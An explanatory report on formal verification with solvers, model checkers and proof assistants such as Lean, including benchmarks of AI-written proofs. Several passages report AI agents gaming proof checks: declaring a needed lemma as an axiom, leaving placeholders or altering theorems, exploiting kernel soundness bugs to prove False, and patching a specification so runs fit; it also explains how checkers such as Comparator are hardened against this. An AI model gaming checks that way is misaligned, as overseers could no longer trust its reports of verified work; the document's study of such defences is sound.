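Even a decidable query that looks trivial can take too long. Janota and Olšák describe a chain of unknowns in which each x equals the next because both equal some y or both equal some z, so the first x must equal the last. But a basic solver doesn't use the equality of neighbouring x's as an intermediate step, so it tries every combination of y's and z's. For 50 links, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. The problem becomes trivial if the solver first looks for equalities that hold in both cases.

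For queries in a suitable theory, solvers are dependable enough to run without supervision. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Amazon's cloud service runs a solver about a billion times a day to check who can access stored data. A typical question is whether one access rule permits anything that a stricter rule forbids. The possible requests are practically unlimited, so they can't all be tested one by one.

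### How Dafny turns a program into queries

Most people who use an SMT solver for verification never write its queries themselves. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer states what must be true before a method runs (the precondition, marked `requires`) and what must be true afterwards (the postcondition, marked `ensures`). Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification*, a university course, uses a method much like this one:

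```
method Middle(lo: int, hi: int) returns (mid: int)
  requires lo + 1 < hi
  ensures lo < mid && mid < hi
{
  mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
}
```

The verifier starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the code. The assignment sets mid to (lo + hi)/2, so the postcondition holds afterwards exactly when lo < (lo + hi)/2 < hi holds beforehand. This is the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand for the code to satisfy the postcondition. The verifier then uses the solver to check whether lo + 1 < hi can be true while the weakest precondition is false. The solver returns "unsat", so the method is correct. Without the `requires` line, the solver would find a counterexample such as lo = 0 and hi = 1, where mid is 0 and so is not greater than lo.

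Dafny's `int` type has no upper limit, so this proof is correct for Dafny but would not cover the same formula copied into Java.

For a loop, the programmer has to supply an invariant, because the verifier can't work backwards through an unknown number of repetitions. The verifier uses the invariant to replace the loop with three queries. For a correct version of the largest-element function, the invariant combines the two loop annotations from the first section: `best` is one of the elements visited so far, and none of them exceeds it.

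1. Can the invariant be false when the loop starts?
2. Can the invariant be true before one more element and false after it?
3. Can the invariant be true when every element has been visited while the postcondition is false?

If the solver returns "unsat" three times, the function is correct for lists of every length. The faulty function fails the first query because it starts `best` at 0.

Dafny rejects a correct program if it lacks a strong enough invariant. Language models can often supply the missing annotations. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus did so for 68% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench when the benchmark appeared. *DafnyPro* (2026) reached 86% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also an old model now.

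A model can safely write invariants if it can't add unproved assumptions, because the verifier checks the invariants too. A wrong invariant makes the proof fail but can't make a faulty program pass. A wrong postcondition is more dangerous because Dafny has nothing to check it against. Dafny's official guide says the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

### Proof certificates

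A "sat" result is easy to check by putting the solver's values into the formulas. An "unsat" result can't be checked this way because it covers every possible value. The solver may have hundreds of thousands of lines of code and change often, and if a bug makes it wrongly return "unsat", the verifier accepts a false claim.

Some solvers, including cvc5, can therefore write out a proof certificate, a list of steps that ends in a contradiction. Each step applies a fixed rule to the assumptions or to earlier steps. For the midpoint claim, a certificate could record the two cases and, for each, which inequalities to add and how many times. A separate checker would only have to add them and confirm that the results are 2 ≤ 1 and 2 ≤ 0. Checking a proof, unlike finding one, requires no search, so a checker can be a few thousand lines long. Anyone who trusts the checker can accept the result without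 trusting the solver.

This makes it possible to use a solver that nobody has carefully reviewed. Janota and Olšák had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write an SMT solver for equalities with unspecified functions. It solved 7,468 problems from a standard set, compared with 7,500 for Z3 and 7,494 for cvc5. During development, it had returned "unsat" for some formulas that had solutions, and they found bugs by comparing its answers on random formulas with those of an established solver.

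The researchers also asked Claude to make the solver produce proofs that Lean could check. Lean confirmed only 285 of 4,169, mostly because its automatic tools couldn't handle the other proofs or ran out of time. None of the proofs turned out to be wrong, but for the 93% that Lean did not confirm, a user would have to trust code that the researchers had barely inspected.

A certificate covers only the solver's reasoning. The midpoint claim for unlimited integers has a perfectly valid certificate, and the Java program still overflows.

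### How a model checker explores a system

A model checker takes a description of a system as a set of states, with one or more starting states and rules for moving between states. It also takes a property that every run must satisfy. It then visits every state the system can reach.

Suppose two processes, A and B, share a printer and use a lock to take turns. Each process first checks whether the lock is free. If it is, the process takes the lock in its next step and starts printing. When it finishes, it frees the lock and returns to checking. A and B must never print at the same time.

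A state consists of what A is doing, what B is doing, and whether the lock is free. The checker begins with the starting state, then visits every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. After four steps it finds a violation:

| Step | Process A | Process B | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Checking | Checking | Free |
| A finds the lock free | About to take it | Checking | Free |
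| B finds the lock free | About to take it | About to take it | Free |
| A takes the lock | Printing | About to take it | Taken |
| B takes the lock | Printing | Printing | Taken |

This sequence is the counterexample trace, and no shorter one exists because the checker visits nearer states first. An ordinary test would hit the problem only if B happened to check the lock in the brief gap between A's check and A's next step.

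The fix is to check the lock and take it in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The system then has only three reachable states: nobody is printing, A is printing, or B is printing. The checker visits all three and finds no violation, which proves the rule for runs of any length.

*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety rules from liveness rules. A safety rule forbids something bad, so a finite run can show a violation. A liveness rule requires something good to happen eventually, so only an endless run can violate it. If the system has finitely many states, an endless run must revisit one of them, so a model checker can report a loop as the counterexample. The repaired lock has such a loop, in which A prints, frees the lock and takes it again forever while B waits. If that matters, the designer must either assume that the system treats both processes fairly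 or use a different lock.

#### State explosion and bounded search

The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of processes. If each of n processes is in one of three positions and a lock is either free or taken, there are up to 2 × 3ⁿ states, or about 118,000 for ten processes and 7 billion for 20. Engineers keep the number down by leaving irrelevant details out of the description, limiting the number of processes, or limiting the length of the runs.

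Bounded model checking hands the last kind of search to an SMT solver. Let Init describe the starting state, Next the permitted steps, and Bad a violation. The solver receives the formula

Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)).

For the faulty lock, the solver returns "unsat" when k is 3 and "sat" when k is 4, and the values of s₀ to s₄ are the trace in the table. An "unsat" result rules out violations only within k steps. A method called k-induction can sometimes remove this limit with a further query, which checks whether k good states in a row could lead to a bad one. If they can't, and the first k states are always good, the rule holds forever.

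Model checking a system only up to a limited size can miss real problems. Cheng and colleagues describe a formal specification of transactions in the database MongoDB that engineers had model-checked with a single router, a component that directs requests. An AI agent found an error that no check with one router could have found. The specification let one transaction use two routers that read the data as of different times, which breaks the rule that a transaction sees one consistent snapshot.

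#### Proofs without a bound

Getting past such limits requires a proof, usually based on an invariant. Raft, a protocol that lets a group of servers keep identical records, divides time into numbered terms and must never have two leaders in one term. This rule is too weak to serve as its own invariant because it allows a state where one server is leading and a second has enough votes to become leader, and the next step breaks the rule. Cheng and colleagues show a proof, written by an AI agent, that therefore adds two conditions to the rule. Every leader must have votes from a majority, and each server must vote for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities share a server, so two leaders in one term would require that server to have voted twice.

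Current models find many such proofs but still fail on more than half of the hardest ones. TLAPS-Bench tests whether they can prove properties of systems described in TLA+, a widely used specification language. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of 70 in at least one of three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well. Sol proved that etcd, a widely used data store, never has two Raft leaders in the same term, but failed to prove that it never loses a committed entry. In another task, Astra had a promising plan but put the whole remaining argument into a single SMT query. The query stalled, and Astra kept resubmitting it without breaking it into smaller parts.

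### When language models write the descriptions

Writing a good description of a complex system used to take experts months, so researchers have tried giving this job to language models. The first attempts to do this from plain language went poorly. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) gave six models summaries of 100 existing TLA+ descriptions and asked them to write the TLA+. They then ran each result through a model checker with the original's settings. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time, but only 16% of its descriptions passed the check. Many failed because they used different names from the settings file. When the prompt included the names, 26% passed.

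Across the three strongest models, 30 descriptions passed without the names, but some of those passes meant very little. Nine never left their starting state, so they had no later states in which to break a rule. Another nine were checked only for whether their variables held the right kind of data. The other 12, or 4% of 300 attempts, described some behaviour and satisfied a rule about it. All three models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested open models on 26 descriptions, and the best result was 14 passes.

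Language models do much better when they can compare a description with a running program. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote TLA+ descriptions of 48 open-source systems from their code. The agent added logging to each program, recorded some runs, and checked that the description allowed them. A description that allowed every possible run would pass this test, so a model checker also tested it against the rules of the protocol.

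The second check caught an incorrect repair on Kudu, a storage system. To make the recorded runs fit, the agent had let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The model checker found that a delayed message could then erase an entry the system had already committed.

When the model checker finds a violation, the agent must reproduce it in the real code. Specula found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. The team had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68. One was a deadlock that had been in GCC's parallel programming library for at least five years and occurred only with a particular ordering of threads. For bugs found by model checking, the median trace had nine steps. The median cost per system was $57, and the median time 3.7 hours.

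Specula found 62 bugs in five of these systems, while the same model without Specula's checks found 2. On *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark for such descriptions, Specula's descriptions of the five systems scored 100% for agreement with the code, compared with 70% for the model alone.

Only 47.5% of the violations that the agent tried to reproduce were real bugs. Nearly all the others led to corrections of the description or the rules. Reproducing violations in the real program removes most false alarms. When the checker finds nothing, there is no violation to reproduce, and the result depends on which behaviour the agent chose to describe and which rules it chose to check. A clean result from Specula is therefore much weaker evidence than a bug report.

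### A direct comparison on clinical rules

Researchers seldom compare a solver, LLM judges, random tests and human experts on the same claims. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (June 2026) did so with rules of the kind that might control an AI system for patient care. Its benchmark contains 832 items, each with a small set of rules and a safety property. One property requires that the system never recommend two drugs that are dangerous together. Others span several visits, such as the requirement that a patient's need for housing help stay on record until someone deals with it.

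The rules could violate the property in 612 items and could not in 220. The researchers established this by trying every input or exploring every reachable state, without using a solver. The solver they tested was Z3, with bounded model checking and k-induction added for items that spanned several visits. The judges saw the rules and the property with neutral names, so the names did not hint at the answer. Random testing used 1,000 inputs or event sequences per item.

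| Method | Violations found, out of 612 | False alarms, out of 220 | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

The researchers had predicted that Z3 would find more violations than the other methods. It found more than random testing, but GPT-5.5 found as many as Z3, though it took about 2,000 times as long. The weaker judge, Qwen3-8B, erred only on an artificially hard part of the benchmark, which hid one faulty rule among many irrelevant ones or required solving integer puzzles. On the 528 violations in the more realistic part, Qwen3-8B was as accurate as GPT-5.5, while random testing missed 27.

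Random testing did worse when a violation depended on more conditions or visits. It found every violation that needed up to four, but only 57% of those that needed six and 36% of those that needed twelve, because random inputs rarely meet many conditions at once. For example, if six conditions must hold together and each holds for a quarter of random inputs, only one input in 4,096 reveals the problem, and 1,000 tests find it about 22% of the time.

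Three physicians reviewed 30 of the items using clinical reasoning alone. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations and raised one false alarm among the ten safe items. They agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.22. On the same 30 items, Z3 and the LLM judge found all 20 violations, and random testing found 18. The sample is too small to measure how well physicians do this work, and they aren't trained to trace how formal rules interact.

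GPT-5.5 found all 612 violations in the sample, but that result is compatible with missing up to about 0.6% of similar ones, and it gives little idea of how the model would do with different rules. Z3's "holds" verdicts, by contrast, rest on proofs that cover every input. The two methods differ less in how far a user can trust a "violated" verdict. GPT-5.5 gave a specific input or series of events for each violation, and all of them reproduced the problem when the researchers ran the rules. A user can run a judge's counterexample and be as certain of the violation as with a solver, but has nothing comparable to run when the judge says a rule set is safe.

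Z3's record depends on the software around it. During the study, the verification program briefly reported a solver timeout as "holds", which would have passed unverified rules. The researchers noticed because they already had the correct answers. An ordinary user wouldn't have them, but requiring a certificate with every "holds" verdict would also expose the error, since a timeout produces no certificate.

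The test conditions favoured both Z3 and the judges. The rules were synthetic and used only true-or-false values, short lists of options and whole numbers within a limited range. They were small enough for the researchers to check exhaustively, so a solver wasn't strictly necessary. The judges read tidy formal rules, so the results are weak evidence of how they would handle doctors' notes or patients' messages.

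The researchers also wrote the benchmark and built the verifier, and one of them, a physician, wrote the safety properties. The answer key and Z3 both used those properties as premises, so a medically wrong property would not have counted against Z3. Real rules about drugs and referrals often have exceptions that such properties would have to include.

To test rules from outside the benchmark, the researchers encoded parts of three published medical guidelines. One calls for urgent treatment in pregnancy when sustained blood pressure reaches 160 for the upper reading or 110 for the lower one. Z3 proved that every such patient would be treated under a correct version of the rules. When "and" replaced "or" in the rules, Z3 found a case where a patient with only one high reading would go untreated. It could find this error because the safety property still used "or". If someone had misread the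 guideline and written "and" in both the rules and the property, the proof would have succeeded.

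## What does it mean that a proof was checked by Lean or another proof assistant?

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle check every proof with a small program called the kernel, much as a small program checks an SMT solver's certificate. A person, a language model or an automatic search may produce the proof, but only the kernel determines whether it passes. Proof assistants can also express far more than an SMT solver's formulas can, including, in principle, nearly all of modern mathematics.

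When Lean or another proof assistant accepts a proof, that is very strong evidence that one formal statement follows from particular axioms and definitions. A reader still needs to know what the statement, axioms and definitions are, and how the check was run.

### From a script to a proof object

This short Lean theorem states that adding any natural number to itself gives an even number:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
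  refine ⟨n, ?_⟩
  exact (Nat.two_mul n).symm
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and its statement, that for every natural number n there is a k such that n + n = 2k. The other two lines are the proof script, a list of instructions for building the proof. The second line uses n as k and leaves a gap for a proof that n + n = 2 * n. Lean's library contains the theorem `Nat.two_mul`, which states that 2 * n = n + n, and the third line reverses this equation to fill the gap.

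Lean runs the script and produces a proof object:

```
fun n => ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The kernel never sees the script. It receives the statement and the proof object, works out what the object proves, and compares the result with the statement:

1. `Nat.two_mul n` applies a theorem that the kernel has already checked, so it proves 2 * n = n + n.
2. `.symm` swaps the two sides, which gives n + n = 2 * n.
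3. The angle brackets pair the number n with this proof. Putting n in place of k in the statement also gives n + n = 2 * n, so the pair proves that a suitable k exists.
4. `fun n =>` introduces n without assuming anything about it, so the result holds for every natural number.

If the script had proposed n + 1 as k, filling the gap would have required a proof of n + n = 2 * (n + 1). This equation is false for every n, so a sound kernel would reject any proof offered for it.

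Lean treats a statement as a type, like "integer" or "list" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as a value of that type. Checking a proof is therefore a form of type checking, which compilers do all the time.

Most scripts leave the routine steps to automatic tools. For example, the third line could be just `omega`, which searches for proofs in basic arithmetic. If `omega` had a bug and built a faulty object, the kernel would reject it. The kernel would also reject a faulty object built by a language model's script, so nobody has to trust the author of a proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), describes Lean as translating whatever users type into the "bare-bones axioms of mathematics" and checking the result.

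Lean is also a programming language, so people can use it to prove theorems about software. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, describes how a general-purpose AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The system then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level and for all data smaller than one gibibyte. This round-trip property doesn't show that compression makes the data any smaller. The rewritten library also had to pass zlib's test suite.

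### What a reader still has to trust

A kernel's verdict depends on four parts of the trusted base.

| Part | What could go wrong | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A bug lets it accept an invalid proof object | Run a second kernel written independently, or prove the kernel correct |
| Axioms | The axioms contradict each other, so they prove everything | List the axioms a proof uses and allow only the standard ones |
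| Definitions | A word in the statement has an unexpected meaning | Read the definitions |
| Harness, the software that runs the check and reports the result | Someone tampers with it, or it misreports what the kernel did | Repeat the check on a clean installation |

Lean has three standard axioms. Under `propext`, two statements are equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians group related objects and treat each group as one object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number. `Classical.choice` provides an element of any type that has at least one. Mathematicians use all three principles routinely.

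The axioms must be consistent, meaning they never prove both a statement and its negation. Kang and Kim show that consistency is also enough to make a proof of a program's safety reliable. Suppose the axioms prove that a program never crashes, but some input makes it crash. Running the program on that input is a finite calculation, so the axioms can also prove that it crashes, which makes them inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Confidence in Lean's axioms therefore has to come from outside them, for example from a proof in a stronger theory.

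### Why a file that compiles may prove nothing

Lean compiles many files that do not contain a complete proof. The simplest case is a placeholder called `sorry`, which overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces with a theorem that 2 = 2:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

People use `sorry` to mark parts of a Lean proof they have yet to write. Lean gives a warning but accepts a proof that contains `sorry`, even for a false statement such as 2 = 3. `sorry` uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, that proves any statement, so `sorryAx` appears in the list of axioms that the theorem depends on.

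Authors can also declare their own axioms. A mathematician may do this openly to use a published result that nobody has formalised yet. But an author could also declare the desired theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, much as Spiwack's coding agent did with a lemma in Rocq.

When a claim depends on a long calculation, some Lean proofs use `native_decide`, an instruction that compiles the calculation, runs it, and records the answer as an axiom. This can be much faster than having the kernel work through the calculation, but the reader has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that there is a known way to subvert such proofs.

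A file may also contain a valid proof of a different theorem. The theorem may be weaker than the original, or the file may change a definition so that the same words become trivially true. Lean files can run programs while they compile, and these programs can add results that the kernel never checked. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes compiling a file from verifying it, and describes placeholders, unsound axioms and altered theorems as common problems in AI-generated proofs.

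Faults in the software around the kernel can also mislead users. While testing GPT-5.6 on code review, the security company Trail of Bits found that Lean 4.33.1 displayed a tiny, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a low-level function outside the kernel that cuts up text. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it.

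### SafeVerify and Comparator

SafeVerify and Comparator are programs that check Lean proofs from people or models who might be trying to cheat. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, maintains Comparator. In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, the check works like this:

1. The graders keep their own copy of the theorem's statement. The model works in a separate container, a closed environment with its own files, and only the text of its submission leaves that container. Changing the local copy of Lean or its library therefore gains it nothing.
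2. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox that limits what it can write to, and determines the verdict outside the sandbox. Any program that runs during compilation therefore cannot change the result.
3. It compares the submitted theorem, and everything the statement depends on, with the trusted copy. This catches altered theorems and redefined terms.
4. It lists the axioms and rejects any beyond the standard three, which rules out `sorry`, added axioms and `native_decide`.
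5. It sends the whole proof through the kernel again from the beginning, ignoring the result of the first compilation. This catches anything that skipped the kernel.

SafeVerify is older and performs similar checks. Adamczewski (2026) explains in *OEIS Open* that it grew out of lean4checker, which also replays files through the kernel. But lean4checker establishes only that everything in a file is sound, so it would pass a correct proof of the wrong theorem. SafeVerify also checks that the file proves the required statement.

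These precautions take time. Xin and colleagues compared SafeVerify and Comparator with their own, lighter check on 1,000 real requests. Their check typically took less than a second, about a tenth as long as SafeVerify and a hundredth as long as Comparator. It checks the statement and the axioms but does not replay the proof, so a submission could still add results that the kernel never checked. Xin and colleagues consider this rare in ordinary AI-generated proofs. The risk is greater when fooling the checker would earn the model a reward.

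### When the kernel is wrong

Replaying a proof doesn't help if the kernel has a bug, and in 2026 people found several in Lean's kernel with the help of AI. Patrick Hulin found one using GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Lean's release notes (2026) for the fix, dated 22 July, point out that such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect Comparator.

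The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. It has been open for nearly a century. Kumar's file contained no `sorry` and passed Lean's kernel, but the proof was wrong.

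Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is never true and from which anything can be proved. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) explains that the kernel had skipped part of the type check for certain complicated definitions. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error, so only a program that sent definitions directly to the kernel could exploit it, and someone writing ordinary proofs would not have hit it by accident. But according to the notes for the repaired version, someone trying to cheat could use the bug even against Comparator.

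Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written Lean kernel. Nanoda had a different bug instead, which its developers had just fixed, and the file exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner suggested that strong models had recently become able to find bugs of this kind.

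De Moura concludes that a second kernel is still useful, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. The second kernel also has to be independent of the first. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Shared errors also make panels of LLM judges less useful than they appear, although independent kernels seem much less likely to fail together than judges that learned from similar text.

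Lean 4.34.0, released in September, fixed three soundness bugs that AI systems had found by deliberately attacking the kernel, and added further checks. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI reported all three, and one of its agents had used one of them to construct two different proofs of `False`. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which discusses the Collatz case, also mentions soundness bugs in other proof assistants, including Isabelle.

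Kang and Kim observe that "this kernel never accepts an invalid proof" is a universal claim about a program, so no number of correct verdicts can establish it. The claim can be proved, however. Kumar's company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar and others have formally verified. The proof of Candle's correctness also relies on a trusted base, but an error there would have to coincide with an error in Candle for Candle to accept a false theorem.

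Kernel bugs are easier to deal with than a judge's errors. Once developers have fixed one, anyone can rerun old proofs and find out which of them depended on it. The Collatz file also failed to convince people who read it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether, within a year, an incorrect Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. Both sides accept that Kumar's proof would not have survived, because reviewers, and even Claude, could see the cheating.

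### Benchmarks that use proofs instead of judges

A proof assistant lets people test AI systems on unsolved problems, which have no answer key. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. The model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. It has one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and Comparator checks whether it has succeeded. Of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the conjectures and the others solved none.

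Earlier benchmarks of open problems required an object that a program could check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that this excludes most research mathematics, which calls for general proofs. This approach also needs special checking code, which can be unreliable. One such benchmark withdrew two problems in July 2026 because its programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Another uses an LLM judge to reject solutions that pass the numerical check by trickery.

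Human experts can also grade new proofs, but they take much longer. In the second round of a project called First Proof, a pool of 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. They would have to repeat this work for every new system. But unlike Comparator, they could assess whether a proof was original and well explained, and could ask for minor corrections.

OEIS Open is a larger set of easier problems. It contains 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, most of which have probably received little attention. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them (30%), as checked by SafeVerify. Each success cost about $10 on average.

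Adamczewski then rechecked all of Claude's submissions with Comparator. It accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected after running out of time or memory, but it did not confirm Claude's solutions to five conjectures because their formal statements had an unusual defect. This lowered the total from 147 to 144. The two checkers disagreed on seven of the 492 conjectures, each time for a clear reason unrelated to whether an argument was convincing.

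*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) counts a problem as solved only if two checkers accept the proof. The paper's own checker forbids added axioms, custom syntax and programs that run during compilation. It then replays the proof in Lean's kernel and compares the statement and definitions with a trusted copy. The second checker, Comparator, repeats the check separately. Because both use Lean's kernel, the second mainly guards against mistakes in the surrounding software.

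If a model appears to solve an open problem, or proves the opposite of a published result, the graders set the problem aside and review its formal statement. They do this because an error in the statement is more likely than a discovery.

| | FrontierMath Erdős | OEIS Open | OpenFrontiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems used | 68 open conjectures | 492 open conjectures | 40 recently solved problems and 10 open ones |
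| Checker | Comparator | SafeVerify | The researchers' own checker and Comparator |
| Review of the formal statements | A mathematician reviewed the 18 new ones, which an AI system wrote | An AI system wrote them, and Adamczewski did not recheck them | AI agents reviewed each one twice |
| Limit per problem | $300 | $50 | 3 hours |
| Best result | 3% | 30% | 7 of the 40 solved problems, without web access |

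None of the three uses an LLM judge to grade proofs, but all three relied on AI systems to write or review at least some of the formal statements. A mistake in a problem's formal statement would affect every verdict on that problem.

Models can also fail these tests even when their mathematics is right. A model may find a correct argument that uses standard results missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It then has to prove those results in Lean too, which may take longer than the argument itself. A low score on FrontierMath Erdős may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability.

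A valid proof doesn't show who discovered it. When Yao and colleagues gave seven models access to the web, the models solved up to 27 of the 40 problems. But in 167 of the 181 successful attempts, the model had first opened a page with a published solution or a link to one. These proofs were still valid, so the researchers measure rediscovery by the results without web access.

### Proofs about existing software

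Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's account of proving security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked on that project with Theorem, a formal methods company, and published the results in October 2026.

The project started from existing tests. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding programs large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. Claude proved in Rocq that the compiled programs for 239 of these entry points always exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and Anthropic's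 account give the conditions:

- **Processor and operating system:** the code is compiled for RISC-V processors and runs in a mathematical model of a RISC-V and Linux environment.
- **Threads:** each test program is single-threaded, so the proofs don't cover errors that arise when several threads run at once.
- **Input size:** the input is smaller than 64 megabytes.
- **Entry points:** the result applies only to the ways in which these test programs use the library.

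Within these limits, the proofs cover every input, and the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. No fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. But the property is weak. The faulty largest-element function from the first section would satisfy it, because it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers rather than crashing.

The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proof for a single program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or some 33 lines per instruction. Nobody could review that much text by hand, but the kernel checks it all, so people need to review only the specification and the model of the processor and operating system.

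Attempts to prove the libraries safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote patches for the bugs, so some of the proofs apply only to the patched versions of the libraries.

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much harder to establish than the absence of crashes, so Claude's results do not amount to 123 times seL4's 20 person-years of work. A fairer comparison with seL4 is another result from the same project as Claude's, a proof that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its format.

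Verifying compiled code removes the compiler from the trusted base. Verifying source code can leave errors in the software underneath. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib written in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which supports every running Lean program but was outside the scope of the proof. A proof about the complete compiled program would cover the runtime but would still depend on an accurate model of the processor.

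Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete 64-bit x86 program running as a Linux process. Zellic and V12 believe it is the first published proof of this kind. The proof covers one program, but they are building a framework they hope to reuse for others.

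### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. The published proof is 129 pages long. In 2024 Buzzard started a community project to formalise a proof of the theorem in Lean. People expected the work to take years.

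In 2026 Claude finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. A research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 generated about six billion tokens to write it. A human researcher gave only occasional instructions about what to work on next. Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument by other mathematicians, so the mathematics was not new, but Claude wrote out every step in a form that a kernel could check.

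Claude's first attempts failed because the dozens of agents working on the proof lost track of each other's work. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform by researchers at Columbia University and their collaborators. According to DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind it, the agents shared a map of theorems and the proofs that connect them. An agent could choose an unproved theorem from the map, or use a theorem that another agent had proved. It did not have to trust the other agent or read the proof, because Lean had already checked the proof.

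This case is unusually favourable for a reader. The final statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and Mathlib already contained it. A comparator confirmed that Claude had proved Mathlib's version, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The difficult concepts appear only in the proof, so a bad definition could make Claude's work harder but couldn't change what the final result means.

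Smaller projects need far fewer resources. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions over three days to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### How to read "checked in Lean"

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Three of the papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. In November, Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog of the Xena project, which helps mathematicians learn Lean. The post lists questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. For many of the OpenAI papers, nobody had yet answered all of these questions, although Buzzard had no reason to expect problems.

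Lean checks the proof of the statement it is given, which may not be the theorem in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

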